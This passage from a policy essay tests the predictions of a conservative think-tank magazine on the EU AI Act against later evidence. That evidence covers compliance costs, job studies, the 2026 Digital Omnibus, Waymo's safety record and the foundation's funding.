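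Hoffmann and Nurski's article supports part of Zīle and Kehris's case. All four want more money for AI and better training, and Zīle and Kehris both complain that European universities offer too few AI degrees. The article does not support the claim that the AI Act is a main reason for Europe's lag, but it does not show that rules have no effect either, because its comparison included no measure of regulation.

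Their second article, on workers' attitudes, further complicates the critics' argument. The share of Europeans comfortable with a robot assisting them at work fell from 47% in 2014 to 35% in 2017, and in countries where acceptance is higher, more workers report that their workplace has robots. Castro, as Cleppe quotes him, also sees distrust as Europe's biggest problem, and wants Europeans to stop treating AI as something to fear and constrain. Hoffmann and Nurski find reasons for the distrust in the technology itself, such as systems workers cannot understand and uncertainty over who is responsible for mistakes. If they are right, some of the duties the critics count only as costs could help AI spread.

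The same article reports that four in ten European businesses had adopted some form of AI, while Mueller puts adoption among non-financial businesses at about 7%. The difference affects his argument, because he describes the Commission's target of 75% by 2030 as nearly a tenfold increase. If four in ten businesses already use AI, reaching the target would require less than a doubling.

### Acemoglu on jobs

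Zīle expects, based on earlier waves of automation, that AI will create at least as many jobs as it destroys in the long run. Acemoglu's article does not support this. Acemoglu and three colleagues examined almost all online job adverts in the United States for 2007 and for 2010 to 2018, treating adverts for workers with AI skills as a sign that a workplace was adopting AI. By this measure, adoption was more common where many tasks suited AI, and the number of adverts for AI skills rose steeply after 2015.

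Workplaces with many tasks suited to AI later advertised fewer jobs of other kinds. But there was no matching slowdown across the most exposed occupations or industries, probably because AI use was still too small to affect them. Acemoglu said of the effect on jobs, "Mostly, it's too soon to tell". By late 2026, companies had blamed AI for a growing number of layoffs, but the United States still had no mass unemployment.

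Acemoglu also argues that governments and companies can steer AI towards uses that create work. Kehris expects industry to sort out the risks and ends his article by asking the EU to "let the AI do its work". The data come from American employers and cannot be used to test any European law, but Acemoglu sees a larger role for governments than Kehris does.

### Evidence since the magazine

*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, still uses Mueller's total, despite the criticism, to call for the Act to be postponed. It also puts the initial cost for a company with 50 workers that makes a high-risk tool at €320,000 or more. Renda and colleagues calculated a maximum of €319,000 for a company of that size, and their figure included the first year's running costs.

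Surveys of firms provide a better benchmark, although they cover regulation of every kind. The EIB's *Investment Report 2024* found that 86% of EU firms employ staff specifically to deal with compliance, at an average cost of 1.8% of turnover. For SMEs the average is 2.5%, or €250,000 a year for a firm with a turnover of €10 million. Renda's team expected a provider to spend €71,400 a year on maintaining its quality system, which would raise that firm's compliance costs by more than a quarter. That would be a substantial burden for a single product, even without Mueller's assumptions.

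More recent work considers the AI Act together with related laws. The European Parliament's *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* examines how the Act fits with the EU's other digital laws, including those on data and cybersecurity. The preface to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study by Hacker, Kilian and Costas, links Europe's competitiveness to streamlining and harmonising existing laws. A company that reports the same facts under several laws would gain little from changes to the AI Act alone. The magazine's critics treat the Act and the GDPR as two examples of the same attitude and do not examine how the two laws' requirements overlap.

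Use of AI has meanwhile spread. The European Economic and Social Committee's *AI as Europe's Strategic Edge*, an account of a meeting of employers' organisations, states that 44% of companies report productivity gains from AI and one in three workers already uses it. The figures come from an interest group. They also describe firms that do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties, so they cannot be used to determine whether those duties will slow adoption. Researchers can begin to measure that only after December 2027.

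## Forecasts, later publications and reception

Almost five years after New Direction's magazine came out, readers can check several of its other predictions. Zīle made the clearest ones about the law itself. He wrote that the negotiations would "drag for years" and feared a repeat of the GDPR, which he thought was already partly out of date when the EU adopted it.

### The law's timetable

Zīle was right about the length of the negotiations, which took more than three years. But this was a safe prediction, because major EU laws often take years, and the GDPR took more than four.

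It is harder to judge whether the Act was out of date on adoption. The 2021 proposal became dated during the talks, but the slow negotiations that worried Zīle also gave Parliament and the Council time to add the chapter on general-purpose models, which made the law more current. According to the European Parliament's research service, that chapter covers the large language models of OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral. If the EU had quickly adopted the Slovenian draft, the law would have expressly excluded such models.

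Better evidence for his prediction comes from 2026, when the EU added to the Act's list of banned practices less than two years after the law had entered into force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, justifies this by "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption, referring to AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Apps that "undress" people in photographs existed well before 2024, so the Act arguably had this gap from the start. But Zīle had complained that the GDPR's old principles held back new technology, whereas the EU added this ban because the AI Act had fallen behind by permitting too much.

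Kehris and Cleppe expected Parliament to push for stricter rules, and Zīle thought a softer approach was unlikely to prevail. At first, they were largely right. The 2021 proposal banned four practices, while the 2024 Act banned eight, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The European Commission now lists nine, including one added from 2026. But the 2024 Act was more lenient than the proposal in some places. For example, it exempts some systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk. Zīle's prediction fits the 2024 Act better than the later changes.

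### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postpones the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

The official reasons for the delay are that firms were still waiting for the technical standards that would show them how to comply, and that several member states were late in setting up the authorities that will supervise the law. According to Parliament's research service, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation.

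None of the magazine's three critics predicted this problem. They objected to the rules themselves, while the European Parliament and Council blame the delays for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". This supports the critics' view that the law would be expensive to follow, but for a different reason. A rule can be expensive to follow because it requires a lot or because nobody has yet explained how to meet it, and more time helps only with the second problem.

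The Omnibus also changes some of the duties themselves, especially for smaller firms. It extends several forms of relief to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff.

| Subject | 2024 Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Simplified system only for microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff | Simplified system for all SMEs |
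| Staff training | Firms must ensure that staff have sufficient knowledge of AI | Firms must support staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee any particular level |
| Supervised trials ("regulatory sandboxes") | Run by national authorities | The Commission's AI Office may also run one, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Systems exempt from the high-risk duties | Provider must register them in an EU database | Provider must still register them but gives less information |

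The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that small firms also get simpler technical documentation. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* adds that the law caps fines for eligible firms.

The change to quality management matters most for the recruitment start-up with 50 employees, which was too large for the simplified system under the 2024 Act but now qualifies. If the start-up has to build a quality system from scratch, the Omnibus reduces its largest expense, although the regulation contains no estimate of the savings.

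The start-up may gain even more from a transitional rule. If it puts its tool on the market before the high-risk duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This advantage may not last long for software that companies update often. The rule also gives firms a reason to launch early and delay major improvements.

Makers of physical products get a narrower definition of a "safety component", one of the features that can make a product's AI high-risk. A component that just adds convenience or improves performance counts only if its failure would endanger people or property. AI in machinery moves almost entirely under the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must update with equivalent safety requirements.

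Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, thinks the changes do too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has mainly gained time. That is fair for large providers of recruitment or credit-scoring software, which will face much the same requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy sixteen months later than planned. It is less fair for small providers, whose quality system becomes simpler. Zīle was therefore partly wrong to expect that a softer approach would not prevail.

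### Self-driving cars

Poręba's article on cars makes few firm predictions and has aged well as a result. He recounts how Elon Musk announced in 2015 that Tesla was two years from a self-driving car, and how Uber sold its self-driving project in 2020. He also quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Argo AI, who said that reaching 90% reliability was fairly easy but that each further "nine" was ten times harder. Poręba concluded that self-driving cars might come later than hoped but that the industry would not turn back. Zīle was more specific and expected much better driving aids, "if not full-self driving technology", within five to ten years.

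When Poręba wrote, Waymo, a sister company of Google, ran driverless taxis in only one part of Phoenix, Arizona. It has since expanded to several American cities and gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week. According to Waymo's own analyses, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. So Zīle's forecast has come true for passengers in the areas Waymo serves. Building cars that can drive themselves anywhere is harder, and Poręba had already noticed that companies were turning from that goal to driving in familiar areas.

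In May 2025, Waymo recalled software after some of its cars had hit gates and chains. Later that year, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation because a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. Waymo recalled software over that problem in December.

This mixed record bears on Bolander's article, in which he found it "highly unlikely" that, with the methods of the time, there would ever be enough data to make driverless cars safe. A single robot, he argued, can find its way from A to B with little more than a map, but in a warehouse with hundreds of robots, each must take the others into account. Researchers needed about a decade and more than a thousand papers to develop algorithms for this. Traffic is harder still, because a car must work out what other road users know and intend, which in Bolander's view takes some form of social intelligence.

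If "safe" means causing fewer injuries than human drivers, Waymo's cars have reached a standard that Bolander thought out of reach with the methods of 2021. Waymo's engineers have both improved their software and collected more miles, and the crash figures cannot separate the two effects, so they do not refute his argument about data. The school bus case may even fit his diagnosis. A human driver who sees a stopped school bus expects children to step into the road, but the Waymo car drove around it. Waymo's cars can make such mistakes and still have a good average safety record, because unusual situations make up a small share of all driving.

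There is weaker support for Poręba's political conclusion that the EU would "without doubt lose out" if it continued to focus primarily on regulation. Waymo is American, but US regulators can investigate its cars and order recalls. The AI Act is also a poor example of rules holding back self-driving cars, because it leaves most requirements for AI in vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle laws. Those laws are due to take up the Act's high-risk requirements later. In the meantime, the Omnibus lets member states permit real-world tests of such systems, which is closer to what Poręba wanted.

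### Leaving the risks to industry

Kehris predicted that the risks of AI would "inevitably be sorted out in the longer term", mainly by companies. He gave no date, so no single failure can disprove the prediction.

Waymo could lose customers and permits if its cars hurt people, so it has strong reasons of its own to make them safe. Even so, its school bus recall came after NHTSA had opened an investigation.

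The market for AI-made sexual images offers no such incentive. An app that produces them earns money from the person who makes the image, while the harm falls on someone else. The European Parliament and Council concluded that the spread of these apps had created "an urgent need" for a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such images and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

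The precautions the regulation suggests are mostly techniques AI companies already know, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Kehris was therefore partly right that the technical solutions would come from industry. But a company that profits from the images has little reason to use these techniques voluntarily. The ban is only days old, so it is too early to tell whether the law will work better than voluntary action.

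### After the magazine

The magazine is still New Direction's only known publication devoted to AI, but the foundation publishes so much that others may exist. The foundation has issued 16 books and regularly adds to a collection of reports in nine languages, according to *New Direction* (Rivera, 2024), a study published by an institute at George Washington University. It is therefore unclear whether the foundation has ever made recommendations on how to implement the final Act.

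Two later texts from wider ECR circles do discuss implementation, but neither can be credited to New Direction. The first, The Conservative's *EU Has Postponed the AI Act* (2025), appeared three days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. It treats the delay as settled, although Parliament and the Council still had to agree. The article repeatedly sets out what the ECR and European conservatives believe, but nothing in it links it to the foundation.

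Some of its complaints resemble those in the magazine, such as the cost of compliance for SMEs and too little investment. It adds that the EU wrote rules before technical standards existed, which the missed deadlines confirm. However, it attributes the delay to politics, citing Politico for the claim that the Trump administration, the technology industry and several European governments had put pressure on Brussels. This does not contradict the official reasons, since governments may have pressed for a delay because the standards were missing.

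The article differs from Zīle on industrial policy. It calls for "digital sovereignty", including stronger European supply chains for semiconductors, cloud services and supercomputers. Zīle had advised the EU against focusing on semiconductors, arguing that market forces would solve the problem. The article also warns against intrusive biometric surveillance and opaque algorithms in public decisions, both of which the AI Act is meant to address.

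In the second text, the press statement *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, members of the ECR parliamentary group explain why they supported the Omnibus in a joint committee vote before Parliament's final decision. Piotr Müller, who handled the file for the group in one of the two committees, called the compromise "a step forward, but only a partial one". He wanted Parliament to remove obligations that firms cannot meet in practice, set realistic deadlines and leave more room for research and business use. Assita Kanko, another ECR member, asked for a balance between fundamental rights and innovation.

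Besides asking for less regulation, the group had proposed that the Commission keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers. Müller regretted that the committees had rejected the idea. Neither Zīle nor Kehris had raised this issue.

The statement does not mention New Direction or its magazine. The group's general position is close to Zīle's and Kehris's, and Zīle is both a member of the group and part of the foundation's leadership. But business associations and several governments made similar demands, so the resemblance cannot show where the group got its ideas.

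### Reception and influence

There is little public evidence of how readers received the magazine. Rivera's study is the most detailed outside account of the foundation among the works discussed here, but it does not mention AI or include any comment from New Direction. Rivera describes the foundation as a place where ECR politicians meet companies, lobby groups and like-minded think tanks, many of them American. In Rivera's view, these contacts have "a considerable influence on ECR politics".

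Rivera provides solid evidence for the contacts, using event programmes, audit reports and official donation records. Most of the foundation's money comes from the EU budget, but it also receives a disproportionate share of donations. Rivera cites the investigative outlet Follow the Money, which calculated that New Direction received 64% of all donations to European party think tanks in 2020 and 42% in 2021, when the ECR Group held about a tenth of the seats in Parliament. The outlet also reported that six connected Czech companies had given the foundation €208,000 since 2017, in breach of the rules on donations, and that regulators had not intervened.

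One donor, the Belgian branch of the American telecoms company AT&T, had an obvious interest in digital policy. It gave the maximum of €12,000 every year from 2012 to 2017 and larger sums in 2018 and 2019. Naweed Khan, who directed the foundation until about 2019, then moved to a senior post at AT&T. The payments came before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and Rivera does not connect them with any publication. They are evidence of a relationship with AT&T, but not evidence that AT&T influenced the magazine.

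Rivera's claim about influence on ECR politics is less well supported than the account of the money. The study does not trace any vote or amendment to a donor or an event. It is also strongly critical of the ECR, whose agenda it calls "increasingly extreme right-wing", and it appeared in a series on the history of the far right. The donation figures come largely from public records, so this is no reason to doubt them, but it is a reason for more caution about the conclusions drawn from them.

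The magazine could have had an effect even if nobody mentioned it publicly. Three of its contributors were MEPs when they wrote, and they could use its arguments in committee or in talks with colleagues without citing it. Rivera notes that much of the discussion at the foundation's events takes place out of public view. A citation would not prove influence either, since politicians often quote a text because it supports what they already think. Stronger evidence would be an amendment to the AI Act that closely followed a proposal in the magazine, together with a record of who had suggested it. The critics' articles contain little that could be traced this way, because they mostly ask for more investment and lighter regulation and propose hardly any changes to specific provisions.
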